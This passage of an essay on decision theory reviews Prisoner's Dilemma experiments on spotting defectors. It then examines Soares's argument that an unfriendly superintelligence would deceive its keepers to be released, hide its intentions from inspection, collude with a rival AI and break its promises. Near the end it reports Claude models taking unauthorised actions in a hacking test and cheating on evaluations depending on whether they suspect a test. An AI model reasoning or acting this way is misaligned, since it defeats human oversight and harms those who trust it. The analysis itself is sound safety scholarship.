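Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument may work only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. That person can treat *r*, *p* and *q* as fixed. If everyone else is also choosing how to behave, those numbers will change, and defectors have an obvious reason to learn to look trustworthy. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* describes this as a possible arms race, in which evolution might improve deception more than detection because defectors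 get a higher payoff.

As with commitments in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist might want to become a conditional cooperator but see no reason to cooperate once the other person has decided to trust her. An LDT agent has the same reason to cooperate that the hitchhiker has to pay, provided the other person saw in her face the decision she is now making.

### Guessing a partner's move

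In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people do this. They put 99 students into groups of three strangers and let each group talk for 30 minutes. The students knew they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and they could make any promises they liked, but nobody would enforce them. Each student then played both of the others and guessed what each would do. The 198 guesses were right more often than chance would predict.

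In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three similar studies and pooled the results with those of three others, by Frank's group, Jeannette Brosig (2002), and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012). The six studies had 702 participants in total.

As with Newcomb's predictor, raw accuracy is a poor measure of skill when most people make the same choice. In the first of the three new studies, players who already knew each other guessed correctly 70% of the time, but random guesses in the same proportions would have been correct 74.5% of the time.

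Sparks and colleagues therefore used odds ratios. They divided the odds that a player guesses "cooperate" about someone who cooperates by the odds that she guesses it about someone who defects. A ratio of 1 means no skill at telling cooperators from defectors. The pooled ratio was 2.19 (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

To compare this with the threshold, suppose a player cooperates exactly when she expects cooperation. Her sensitivity is then the chance that she guesses "cooperate" about a cooperator minus the chance that she guesses it about a defector. An odds ratio doesn't settle that difference, which also depends on how trusting players are in general, but it does set a ceiling:

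$$s \le \frac{\sqrt{\text{odds ratio}}-1}{\sqrt{\text{odds ratio}}+1}$$

Players reach the ceiling when they are wrong equally often about cooperators and defectors. For the pooled ratio, that means guessing "cooperate" for 60% of cooperators and 40% of defectors.

The sensitivity needed to make cooperation worthwhile depends on the game's payoffs. Frank's group paid $3, $2, $1 and $0, which is three times Gauthier's payoffs, so the threshold is again 1/2. It is also 1/2 for Brosig, for Reed and colleagues, and for the first study by Sparks and colleagues, because their payoffs are equally spaced too. In the other two studies, the payoffs were 4, 2.25, 1.5 and 0 Canadian dollars. Mutual cooperation earned each player only 75 cents more than mutual defection, so the threshold is above 2/3.

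| Study | Participants | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio | Highest possible sensitivity | Sensitivity needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 10 | 2.58 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 25 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 2 | 84 | 30 | 2.19 | 0.19 | over 0.67 |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 3 | 158 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 | 0.33 | over 0.67 |
| All six studies pooled | 702 | 10 to 30 | 2.19 | 0.19 | at least 0.50 |

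None of these is close to a sensitivity of 1/2, which requires an odds ratio of at least 9. Even the upper end of the pooled confidence interval allows a sensitivity of at most 0.31.

Gauthier's condition isn't met either, at least for people who guess this well. When players are wrong equally often about both kinds of people, *p*/*q* is about 1.5, but the condition requires it to exceed 2 in any population. More suspicious players would have a higher *p*/*q*, but it could never exceed the odds ratio. Sparks and colleagues found that players instead expected too much cooperation.

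The analysis leaves out players who announced that they would defect. Their partners believed them in every known case, so including them would raise the scores. The scores therefore reflect the harder task of spotting people who hide their intentions. Results also vary between studies more than chance would explain, so the average may combine situations in which people read each other fairly well with others in which they can't at all.

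*Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) describes a situation of the second kind. In the study, 105 students chatted for ten minutes in same-sex groups of three and learned about the game only afterwards. The payoffs were $9, $6, $3 and $0, so the threshold is again 1/2. Players cooperated 66% of the time. They guessed correctly 109 times out of 206, when chance would have produced 108.1 correct guesses, so their sensitivity was about 0.01.

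Players seem to have based their guesses about their partners mostly on their own moves. In 87% of cases, a player's guess matched the move she had already made. With her own move held constant, she was *more* likely to expect cooperation from people who scored high on a test of psychopathic traits. Manson and colleagues suggest that such people come across as charming. They also counted four gestures that earlier research had linked to defection: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None of these predicted what players did.

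People who watched a video of the conversation, without knowing they would have to guess, did slightly better than the people in it. They got 228 of 409 guesses right, compared with 210.4 expected by chance. That is a sensitivity of about 0.10, though this could easily be luck.

### What two minutes of talk can do

Players in the studies that Sparks and colleagues pooled knew about the game while they talked, but players in Manson's experiment did not. Perhaps players learn less from a stranger's manner than from what the stranger says about the game. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports an experiment that helps to separate the two.

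Pairs of students at the University of Amsterdam played a single game with payoffs of €12, €8, €4 and €0, and the analysis covered the choices of 276 students. Some pairs met in silence for ten seconds after choosing, and others did so before choosing. A third group talked for two minutes before choosing but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, which ruled out promises. A fourth group talked for two minutes without restriction.

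The published figures for pairs are enough to work out how often cooperators and defectors met with cooperation, and what each earned on average.

| Meeting | Players who cooperated | Partner cooperated with a cooperator | Partner cooperated with a defector | Sensitivity | Cooperators earned | Defectors earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, after choosing | 21% | 17% | 23% | −0.06 | €1.33 | €5.82 |
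| Silent, before choosing | 24% | 33% | 21% | 0.12 | €2.67 | €5.71 |
| Talk without promises | 43% | 52% | 37% | 0.15 | €4.13 | €6.93 |
| Unrestricted talk | 77% | 88% | 41% | 0.47 | €7.02 | €7.29 |

In the group with unrestricted talk, the apparent sensitivity is 0.47, just short of the 0.50 needed for cooperation to pay, and defectors earned slightly more, by €0.27. The group had only 37 pairs, so the true sensitivity could easily be above 0.50. In the other three groups, the correlation between partners' moves wasn't statistically significant.

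*Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) similarly reports that players who could make promises face to face predicted each other's moves better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than conditional cooperators. Biologists call a visible mark that lets cooperators find one another a "green beard". The paper argues that accurate prediction is not evidence of such a mark, because evolution would still favour the selfish.

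Promises account for much of the 0.47. Of the 74 players who could talk freely, 61 made at least a weak promise to cooperate, and 54 of them kept it. Only 3 of the 13 who made no promise cooperated. A player who ignored her partner's face and cooperated whenever he made such a promise would have cooperated with 95% of the cooperators and 41% of the defectors, a sensitivity of 0.54. The players' own judgement seems to have been less sensitive. On average, they put the chance of cooperation only 37 percentage points higher for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected.

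But an agent can make a promise while intending to defect. When her partner responds to the promise, his move depends on what she will do, and not just on what she says, only if he can tell a sincere promise from a false one. In this experiment, only seven players broke their promises, too few to show whether their partners suspected anything.

The lie-detection figure is more relevant here. If the judges heard equal numbers of lies and truths, 54% accuracy corresponds to a sensitivity of 0.08, regardless of how their mistakes were split between the two. An LDT agent who has just exchanged promises with a stranger should therefore expect him to act almost the same whether or not she means to keep hers.

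Higher stakes don't obviously help. He and colleagues cite two studies of television game shows in which contestants could talk freely before deciding whether to share a prize or try to take all of it. Neither study found any correlation between the two contestants' choices.

The hitchhiker gives up so little that a sensitivity of 0.08 is far more than she needs, as long as the driver acts on it. In a game with equally spaced payoffs, the same sensitivity is less than a sixth of what is required. People may predict close friends better, though the evidence is limited. In Brosig's experiment, the few players who already knew each other predicted every move correctly, but acquaintances in the first study by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

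### Honour, habit and reputation

Cooperation rose from 21% to 77% in He and colleagues' experiment, so something other than people reading each other accurately must explain much of the increase. People may cooperate because they feel bound by their word, usually cooperate, or fear for their reputation.

In Parfit's version, an honourable hitchhiker and a selfish LDT agent both pay the driver, so a willingness to pay tells us little about how a person reasons. They act differently if the driver can't read faces and rescues everyone who promises to pay. The honourable hitchhiker still pays him, but the selfish LDT agent keeps her $1,000, because he would have driven her whether or not she was going to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that many people would pay Parfit's driver but take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. They suggest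 that the hitchhiker story's moral overtones may explain the difference, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life.

An experiment by Ismayilov and Potters (2014), which He and colleagues describe, makes roughly this change. Some players in a trust game wrote promises that the experimenters never delivered. The players knew this, yet they still tended to keep their word, even though their partners could not have relied on promises they never received. Ismayilov and Potters concluded that trustworthy people are more likely to promise, and that promising doesn't make people trustworthy.

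He and colleagues think that promises do have some force of their own. They estimated how willing players were to cooperate at each level of confidence in their partner when no promises were possible. Based on that estimate, the greater confidence of players who could talk freely would alone have produced a cooperation rate of 62%. The actual rate was 77%. They attribute the difference, about 26% of the total increase in cooperation, to commitment, and the other 74% to "type recognition", or players' judgements of what kind of person they were facing.

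That second label can be misleading because it covers any cooperation that comes from greater confidence in the partner, whether or not the confidence is justified. Bruttel and Petrishcheva (2024), in *Does communication increase the precision of beliefs?*, also found that communication makes players more optimistic about their partners. A player who becomes optimistic about everyone will cooperate more without becoming any more sensitive. He and colleagues also asked for these judgements after players had chosen, and they acknowledge that some players may have been justifying what they had already done. The self-regarding guesses in Manson's experiment make this more plausible.

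Instinct can explain cooperation between people who have learned nothing about each other. *The evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) describes simulated agents that evolved to deal with repeated encounters and were also generous in one-time encounters. An agent can rarely be sure that it won't meet someone again. It loses little by being generous to a stranger it never sees again, and much more by cheating someone who could have become a lasting partner. The 21% in Amsterdam who cooperated before meeting their partners could have been acting on such an instinct.

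But people still respond to the payoffs, despite habit. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, had people play a single game and changed only the reward for mutual cooperation. As the reward increased, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 60%, and players expected more cooperation from one another.

Reputation is harder to remove. Players in these experiments often attend the same university, and Sparks and colleagues doubt that players who are promised anonymity believe they will never meet again. They note that even pictures of eyes can make people more cooperative. Guesses were most accurate in their third study, where players learned each other's moves. Perhaps players who expected their moves to be revealed were more careful to do what they had said they would, though one study can't establish that.

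The Amsterdam experiment partly controls for reputation, because everyone met their partner at some point. Players who met only after choosing still had to face the person they might have cheated, and 79% of them defected. The experiment can also separate the effect of seeing a partner from the effect of talking to one, and talk with promises from talk without them. But a player who breaks a spoken promise risks being known as a liar, while one who defects after a silent meeting does not, so the experiment can't separate a dislike of lying from a fear of being caught.

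The reason her partner cooperates matters to an LDT agent. A partner who keeps his word out of honour will cooperate even if she secretly means to cheat him, so after the promises he is much like a cooperate-rock. A partner who fears exposure responds to what others will learn about him, which doesn't depend on her decision either. Gauthier's argument works only if the partner would notice her intention and change his own move.

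None of these experiments measures that directly, because players chose whether to be honest, and honest people may differ from cheats in many other ways. In a better test, two players would exchange promises, the experimenter would secretly offer one of them, chosen by a coin toss, a large bonus for defecting, and the two would then continue talking. If her partner cooperated as often when she was offered the bonus as when she wasn't, his move would not depend on hers.

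## Humans and a superintelligent AI

Strangers in an experiment are about equally good at reading each other. Soares's 2022 essay, which introduced his rock marked "cooperate", is about a much less even pairing, between people and an AI that is or will become far more intelligent than they are. Some readers of decision theory had hoped that such an AI would leave humanity something in a spirit of cooperation if it followed LDT, but Soares argued that it wouldn't. The AI in his example wants only paperclips, which stand for any goal unrelated to human welfare.

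### The key to the box

Suppose people keep this AI on a computer that it can't leave unless they release it. If they never do, it gets no paperclips. If they do, it will become powerful enough to turn everything reachable from Earth into paperclips. They offer to release it if it will later give them half of this reachable universe. If it kept the deal, both sides would do better than if it stayed on the computer.

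Soares doubts that events would get this far. He expects the AI to manipulate its keepers or break out, or a hurried bureaucracy to release it because a competitor is close behind. He sets all this aside to show that the bargain fails anyway:

1. The keepers have to act first. When the time comes to pay, the AI is so powerful that they can't punish it for refusing.
2. The AI then considers whether they would have kept it in the box if it had been going to refuse.
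3. If they would have, it owes its freedom to its decision to pay. An LDT agent in that position pays, just as the hitchhiker pays a driver who could read her face.
4. If they would have released it anyway, paying gains it nothing, so it keeps everything.

The keepers don't fully understand the AI, so they are tempted to guess whether it will honour the bargain. A guess that frees an AI that would honour it also frees a traitor that looks the same to them, and the traitor ends up with twice as many paperclips as the AI that keeps its word. The keepers are tempted because the AI seems to follow LDT, and they might give it perhaps a 50% chance of honouring the bargain. That would get them a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than they expect from the next AI that somebody builds.

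Let *p* be the probability that they release the AI if it would pay, and *q* the probability that they release it if it wouldn't. If it owes them a share *x* of the universe, paying is worth *p*(1 − *x*) to it and refusing is worth *q*. Paying is better when

$$p - q > x\,p$$

The left side is the keepers' sensitivity. If they want half of the universe, they must be more than twice as likely to release an AI that would give it to them as one that wouldn't.

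| How the keepers decide | They release a payer | They release a traitor | The payer expects | The traitor expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They guess | 100% | 100% | 50% of the universe | 100% |
| They read it slightly | 60% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| They read it well | 90% | 10% | 45% | 10% |

The second row is about the best that people could have done with each other in the pooled face-to-face experiments.

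Keepers who judge payers and traitors equally well need to be right only two-thirds of the time to make paying worthwhile. But the probabilities must hold for the particular AI in the box, given everything it knows, not just on average over many AIs. If it knows that its keepers can't tell what it will do, their success with other AIs gives it no reason to pay. Soares grants that people who inspected a range of AIs would probably approve more of the friendly ones than the unfriendly. But the paperclip-maker cares only whether its keepers' decision to release it, with exactly the code it has, depended on what that code would later do.

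### Honest and false legibility

An AI that would give humans half of the universe if released has a strong incentive to let its keepers see that intention, because they will then release it and it will get the other half instead of nothing. But an AI has an even stronger incentive to fake that intention and keep everything, and keepers who can't read its mind well can't tell the difference. Today's AI systems consist of billions of numbers that nobody fully understands, and Soares argues that such a system can't offer any evidence of honesty that a dishonest one couldn't also offer. Letting it argue its case at length only gives it more chances to fool people.

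The problem remains even if the keepers correctly see that the AI follows LDT and makes bargains. Suppose the AI cooperates only with those who know its mind well enough to find a password, say "potato", that it has hidden in a part the keepers find obscure. They notice the obscure part, but they understand most of the rest and conclude that the AI is probably safe. An alien superintelligence that inspects the same mind finds the password, so the AI cooperates with the alien and cheats the keepers.

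Other civilisations might refuse on principle to deal with an AI that hides passwords, but Soares expects them to be too rare to matter, as he does judges who protect rocks. He is less sure about partners who can barely read the AI without its extra complications and can't read it with them. He says the amount of obscurity that would benefit the AI depends on how many easy victims there are compared with partners it would scare off.

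The keepers would also need to read exactly what the AI had committed itself to. Soares imagines that they want their half made into diamonds and define a diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI doesn't think in English, and many nearby concepts would fit that definition but be worthless to them. What people want is much harder to define than a diamond. One reader objected that a superintelligence would know what they meant, probably better than they did. It surely would, but its knowing doesn't help them check that its commitment refers to what they meant.

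Competition weakens the humans' position further. Another reader described a case in which the first AI wants paperclips and a rival laboratory is about to release a second AI, which wants staples. The first AI can get half of the universe by dealing honestly with its keepers. It could instead stay illegible to them, so that they leave it in the box and the second AI takes over, provided that the second AI would then make three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. Both AIs prefer this outcome to the first AI's bargain with the keepers, and it leaves the keepers with nothing. If the two AIs can model each other and the keepers can model neither, the keepers can't make a counter-offer that either AI has reason to honour.

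### A used car

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2025) gives a version of the argument in which both sides badly want a deal. People can still shut the AI down, but it could grow into a superintelligence. In two months a reckless developer will finish another AI, which would destroy both humanity and the first AI. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the first AI may be able to bind itself to a deal, but they argue that people couldn't distinguish a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake about what the AI will do once it has grown. The AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind, but they would have no way to check the tools.

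A young AI could be honestly mistaken about what it will do later, which adds a difficulty to the 2022 argument. It may sincerely intend to honor its promise, and its keepers may read that intention correctly. But few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a superintelligence may regard its younger self's promises in much the same way. The keepers therefore have to predict how a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet will reason.

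A sense of honour would make this unnecessary, since an honourable AI would keep its word whether or not anyone had read it correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect AIs to have one. They think evolution gave humans an instinct for keeping promises because that was easier than making them able to work out when a good reputation would benefit them. Training an AI differs from evolution and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. People also tend to stop acting honourably towards those with much less power, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs trained to talk like honourable people may keep their word, and they say that people should keep promises they make to AIs.

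Two superintelligences wouldn't need to rely on each other's honour, because each could examine the other's mind and verify what it would do, much as two FairBots do by proof. They could also build a third AI together, check that it was fair to both, and hand over their power to it in small steps. People could take part in either arrangement only if they could check a superintelligent mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people in this position to someone deciding whether to buy a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one nothing. The salesman, who knows whether the car works, asks $8,000 and insists that it does. If she thinks the car works with probability *c*, her expected gain from buying is 10,000*c* − 8,000 dollars, so she should buy only if *c* is above 80%.

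The buyer's confidence does not make the salesman honest. Suppose supplying a working car costs him $4,000 and supplying a broken one costs him nothing. An honest sale then earns him $4,000 and a dishonest one $8,000. If he sees that she will buy whatever he brings, he brings a broken car. Like the AI that owes half of the universe, he gains by honesty only if he is more than twice as likely to make the sale with a working car.

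The buyer could hire a mechanic. If the mechanic passes 90% of working cars and 30% of broken ones, a salesman who can't predict the result does better to bring a working car. The buyer needs a more accurate inspection when salesmen don't respond to incentives. If half of them bring broken cars regardless, a car that passes has only a 75% chance of working, and she shouldn't pay $8,000 for it.

That is not reassuring if the salesman knows which faults the mechanic overlooks, because he will then bring a car with one of them, and the 30% becomes 100%. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly assume that their salesmen are smarter than the buyer and can tell whether she is easy to fool. Such a salesman is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to treat people the same way.

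### One part in 10²⁴

People might accept much less than half of the universe. Soares considers a single star system, which he estimates is about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe. Because the AI would be giving up so little, even a remote chance that the keepers had read it correctly might seem to give it reason to leave people that much.

Suppose the AI assigns probability *d* to the humans having read it correctly, in which case they would have kept it in the box if it were going to refuse. With probability 1 − *d*, they would have released it regardless. Giving them a share *x* of the universe leaves the AI with 1 − *x*, while refusing has an expected value of 1 − *d*. The AI therefore gives them the share only if *d* is greater than *x*. To refuse them a single star system, it must put the probability that they read it correctly below one in 10²⁴.

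Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that sure. Suppose it starts with even odds on whether its keepers were guessing or reading it. Each independent piece of evidence that is twice as likely if they were guessing doubles the odds that they were. After 80 such pieces, or bits, the odds are about 10²⁴ to 1. Soares says about 75, which is slightly too few. The table shows how many bits the superintelligence needs before it can refuse other shares.

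| Share that the people ask for | Bits of evidence needed to refuse |
|---|---|
| Half | 1 |
| A millionth | 20 |
| A trillionth | 40 |
| One star system | 80 |

The evidence could come from records of what the keepers examined, or from scans of their brains. If they never noticed the password, that alone might provide many bits of evidence. Soares accepts that a person has a better than 10⁻²⁴ chance of reading an AI correctly. But either success or failure would leave traces, and the AI looks for them afterwards.

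This argument assumes that the keepers failed to read the AI correctly. If they had succeeded, the same investigation would reveal that, and an LDT agent would pay. The agent can adopt a policy of paying only those who could read it, and it loses nothing by this policy when it deals with people who couldn't.

The claim also assumes that the evidence is independent, which I think is its weakest part if the calculation is taken literally. Eighty observations interpreted with one theory of the human mind are all worthless if that theory is wrong. If the AI gave its theory even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong in a way that hid a real dependence, *d* could not fall below about 10⁻¹², which is a trillion times the value needed to make paying a star system worthwhile.

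Soares gives a partial answer when discussing another remote possibility, that the AI is in a simulation. He sees no reason why the simulators should reward kindness to humans rather than, say, skill at making paperclips. Unknown errors might likewise include cases where sparing people leaves the AI worse off, so *d* should include only the net balance in favour of paying. One of his readers made a related point about LDT itself. Even if an AI sees logical dependence almost everywhere, including between its decisions and its keepers' guesses, a dependence that nobody understands is as likely to work against the keepers as for them.

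### A trillionth of the universe

Soares's critics most commonly accept his claim about half of the universe but argue that it doesn't matter, because people could live well on a millionth or a trillionth of the universe. One critic says that the two sides don't really disagree about large shares, and that an AI might well spare a tiny one because it cares slightly about humans or because of a bargain with someone else.

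Soares replies that a star system still makes a lot of paperclips, so an AI that wants as many as possible won't give one away for nothing. He grants that this doesn't hold for every goal. An AI that mainly wants to protect its own reward signal has little use for the last star, and might give it up for a small chance of some benefit. He thinks instilling concern for humans is about as hard as the whole problem of giving an AI good goals. If an AI did have that concern, people would survive because of its goals rather than its decision theory.

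By sparing people, the AI may also lose more than the matter they live on. The fastest way to expand might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory, and if the AI expanded more slowly, it would lose distant galaxies that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. That is about 200 trillion times as much as a star system, so the AI would need only about 32 bits of evidence, rather than 80, to refuse to spare people. Matolcsi suggests that the delay might be much shorter, since a careful AI would want time to think before launching probes anyway, and could build its factories on Mars.

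### Survivors elsewhere

In Matolcsi's main proposal, the AI deals with a different partner. If humanity, or a civilisation much like it, succeeds somewhere in building a friendly superintelligence, that civilisation could run many convincing simulations of societies about to build AI. When an AI takes over a simulated world and leaves the people there alone, the simulators give it ten real planets. If it harms the people, it gets none, though the simulators might let it keep running on a server. A young AI that has just taken over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in such a simulation, so it may give up one planet for a chance of ten.

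If the AI decides only by the probability that it is in a simulation, it should spare the Earth when that probability is above 1 in 11. Soares objects that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that cares about paperclips in the real world. Such an AI should consider how much of reality the successful civilisations control and how much they will offer it for sparing the Earth. Matolcsi agrees for an ideal LDT agent, but thinks the first AI to take over might reason less ideally.

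For an AI of the kind Soares has in mind, let *w* be the weight of the worlds in which people succeed, and suppose they pay *N* planets for each one spared. Sparing the Earth is worthwhile when

$$wN > 1 - w$$

If people succeed in one world in a million, they must give up about a million planets, which is a negligible part of a universe with 10²⁴ star systems. The bargain fails only when *w* is so small that everything the survivors own would be too little to trade for a single star.

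Soares thinks *w* could be that small. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits into branches. If humanity failed because of deep incompetence, perhaps 75 quantum coin tosses would have had to land differently for the same people to survive. Matolcsi and another reader answered that chance events decide who is born and who falls ill, so a few tosses can change a great deal. If one researcher's existence lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, the chance event that led to his birth already changes the risk by far more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares agreed that 75 tosses starting fifty years ago would probably be enough. He said he had meant the number to show what a star would be worth, not as an estimate, and that survivors in branches that split off so early would have many other doomed worlds to rescue.

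A wider version of the scheme is an insurance pool of civilisations. Each member that succeeds gives AIs a millionth of its resources in exchange for sparing the members that failed. If one in a thousand succeeds, and the AIs' share reduces the amount by another factor of a thousand, the failed members still get a trillionth each. Soares worries that failures would be correlated across the pool, and that others would bid for the same resources. He also doubts that alien members would know what humans wanted.

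Soares originally argued that survivors could only guess which AIs arose elsewhere, so nearly all their simulations would be of AIs that never existed, and a real AI could tell that it was unlikely to be one of them. Matolcsi offered him a bet on the dispute, to be decided by judges. While they were settling the terms, Matolcsi persuaded him that this argument was wrong, since the simulators could, for example, watch for real young civilisations nearby that were about to release an AI. Soares now accepts that a non-negligible share of aliens might pay under something like a contract, but he thinks the scheme amounts to selling humans to aliens, and expects the result to be strange rather than pleasant.

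Even if the scheme works, the people on the doomed Earth are not the AI's negotiating partners and, like the rocks that judges protect, benefit only because somebody else responds to how the AI treats them. The survivors can be partners because they have their own superintelligence to model the young AI. Matolcsi hopes that present-day people help a little by resolving to give up planets if they succeed, since their resolve is linked to that of their luckier counterparts. Soares compares this to a child who sees a fireman rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were big enough. One reader doubted that anyone can bind their descendants, who will no longer be afraid and may have better uses for the planets.

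The doomed humans can't make the scheme work using only what the AI leaves them. Suppose they promise to use their half of the universe to run copies of the AI, and to reward it with 1% of the universe if it was generous. The AI would end up with 51%, when it could have had everything. Soares says that threatening to mistreat the copies wouldn't work either, because an LDT agent would ignore the threat. Matolcsi avoids this objection by offering only rewards.

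### A contract instead of a model

The parties may not need to understand each other in such detail. In a LessWrong discussion of trade between agents that never meet, one participant proposed that the agents rely on a small shared contract. The contract is a simple computation that each agent lets influence its actions, as people do with a law or a social norm. The computation gives the same output whoever runs it, so the agents can coordinate through it even though neither could simulate the other.

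The other participant asked how one could know that a giant, messy agent would follow the contract rather than laugh at those who did. The reply was that the contract must reason about what sorts of agents follow it, and can do so in general terms without examining individual agents. That might work for a large population in which many agents are known to follow the contract, but it doesn't help people decide whether to release one particular AI.

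A contract reduces how much humans need to know about the other agent. Like a driver who judges only whether a hitchhiker will pay, they can ignore most of the agent's mind. But they still have to judge correctly whether it will follow the contract when doing so no longer benefits it, which is exactly what a traitor would hide. The participant who doubted the proposal suggested looking at agents while they are still small, when others can see what they commit to, and letting those agents check later that the other side did its part. Yudkowsky and Soares's young AI is such an agent, but in their view the plan fails because nobody can verify that the AI's commitment will survive its growth.

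### Better tools for reading an AI

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, argues that people might learn to read an AI well enough for their decision to release it to depend on its plans. Researchers are looking for ways to make an AI reveal what it knows or believes, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. If they succeed, even for a limited range of questions, an AI could no longer trick its keepers into a bad deal. Noosphere89 also expects people to have time to use such tools, putting the chance that the first human-level AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding at 2% to 3%.

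This would meet the condition in Soares's argument, at least for an AI that knew what it would do. It wouldn't be enough if the AI were mistaken about what it would do later, because a tool that reads the AI's beliefs would reproduce the mistake.

Soares's answer is that people with such tools wouldn't need to bargain. Verifying that an AI will treat them well unconditionally should be easier than verifying that it will do so because of a complicated deal, so anyone who can verify the deal could build a friendly AI instead. But people who can recognise a friendly AI may still be unable to make one. If only one design in a trillion is friendly, a perfect test will reject almost everything they build, whereas a bargain gives an unfriendly AI a reason to do the work for them.

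Soares addresses this point with a scheme in which people keep the unfriendly AI suspended unless it writes the code of a second AI, one that they can verify would use 0.1% of the universe for paperclips and the rest for human ends. This is still a bargain, but people inspect the second AI before running it, so they never have to trust a promise. A reader doubted that the unfriendly AI would accept so little, since all the AIs that people might build could adopt a policy of refusing any offer below half, and people racing other laboratories couldn't keep rejecting them forever. That objection concerns the size of the AI's share. Soares's main point stands as long as people can check the second AI's code, which would require far better tools than they have.

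Researchers still find it hard to predict how today's models will behave in new situations. In its own tests, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found Claude Mythos 5 better behaved than other developers' models. Yet according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government hacking test. After incidents of this kind, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Tests are also less informative when a model suspects it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that adding a line saying a task was part of a benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while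 the previous version's rate hardly changed. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, though it acknowledges that such awareness affects how confident it can be in the model's safety. None of these models is a superintelligence hiding its plans, but anyone who relied on Fable 5.2's result with the added line would have expected only about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

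### What Yudkowsky meant in 2009

In a comment on Soares's essay, Wei Dai wrote that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the belief Soares was criticizing. In their 2009 dispute about smart and simple players, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would cooperate even in secret, because simple players could work out what the smart ones would decide. Dai took this to imply that people could cooperate with an LDT agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as long as they didn't wrongly expect it to defect. For AI, this would mean that people who couldn't make a superintelligence friendly should build one anyway, and that it should treat them well in return.

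Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called such agents friendly. He thought he would have said that they coordinate well with each other, but not so well with humans. He had used "simple player" to mean one that couldn't work out which games were secret but could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully. No human can simulate a superintelligence that way. He said he hadn't realised the discussion was about humans, and apologised for the misunderstanding.

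Dai pointed out that his original essay mentioned humans in its first paragraph, and that Yudkowsky had described Dai as running a small simulation of a smart player in his head. The old exchange supports Dai on this. But even then, Yudkowsky had said that a smart player would disregard anyone whose action didn't depend on its real decision. Another participant applied the same condition to AI, arguing that people could expect good treatment only if their choice to build it depended on whether it would treat them well, and at present it doesn't. Dai complained that Yudkowsky had once been too optimistic about how well people could predict such an agent, but he didn't claim that they could meet the condition. He later regretted spending so much of everyone's time on what he called a historical footnote.
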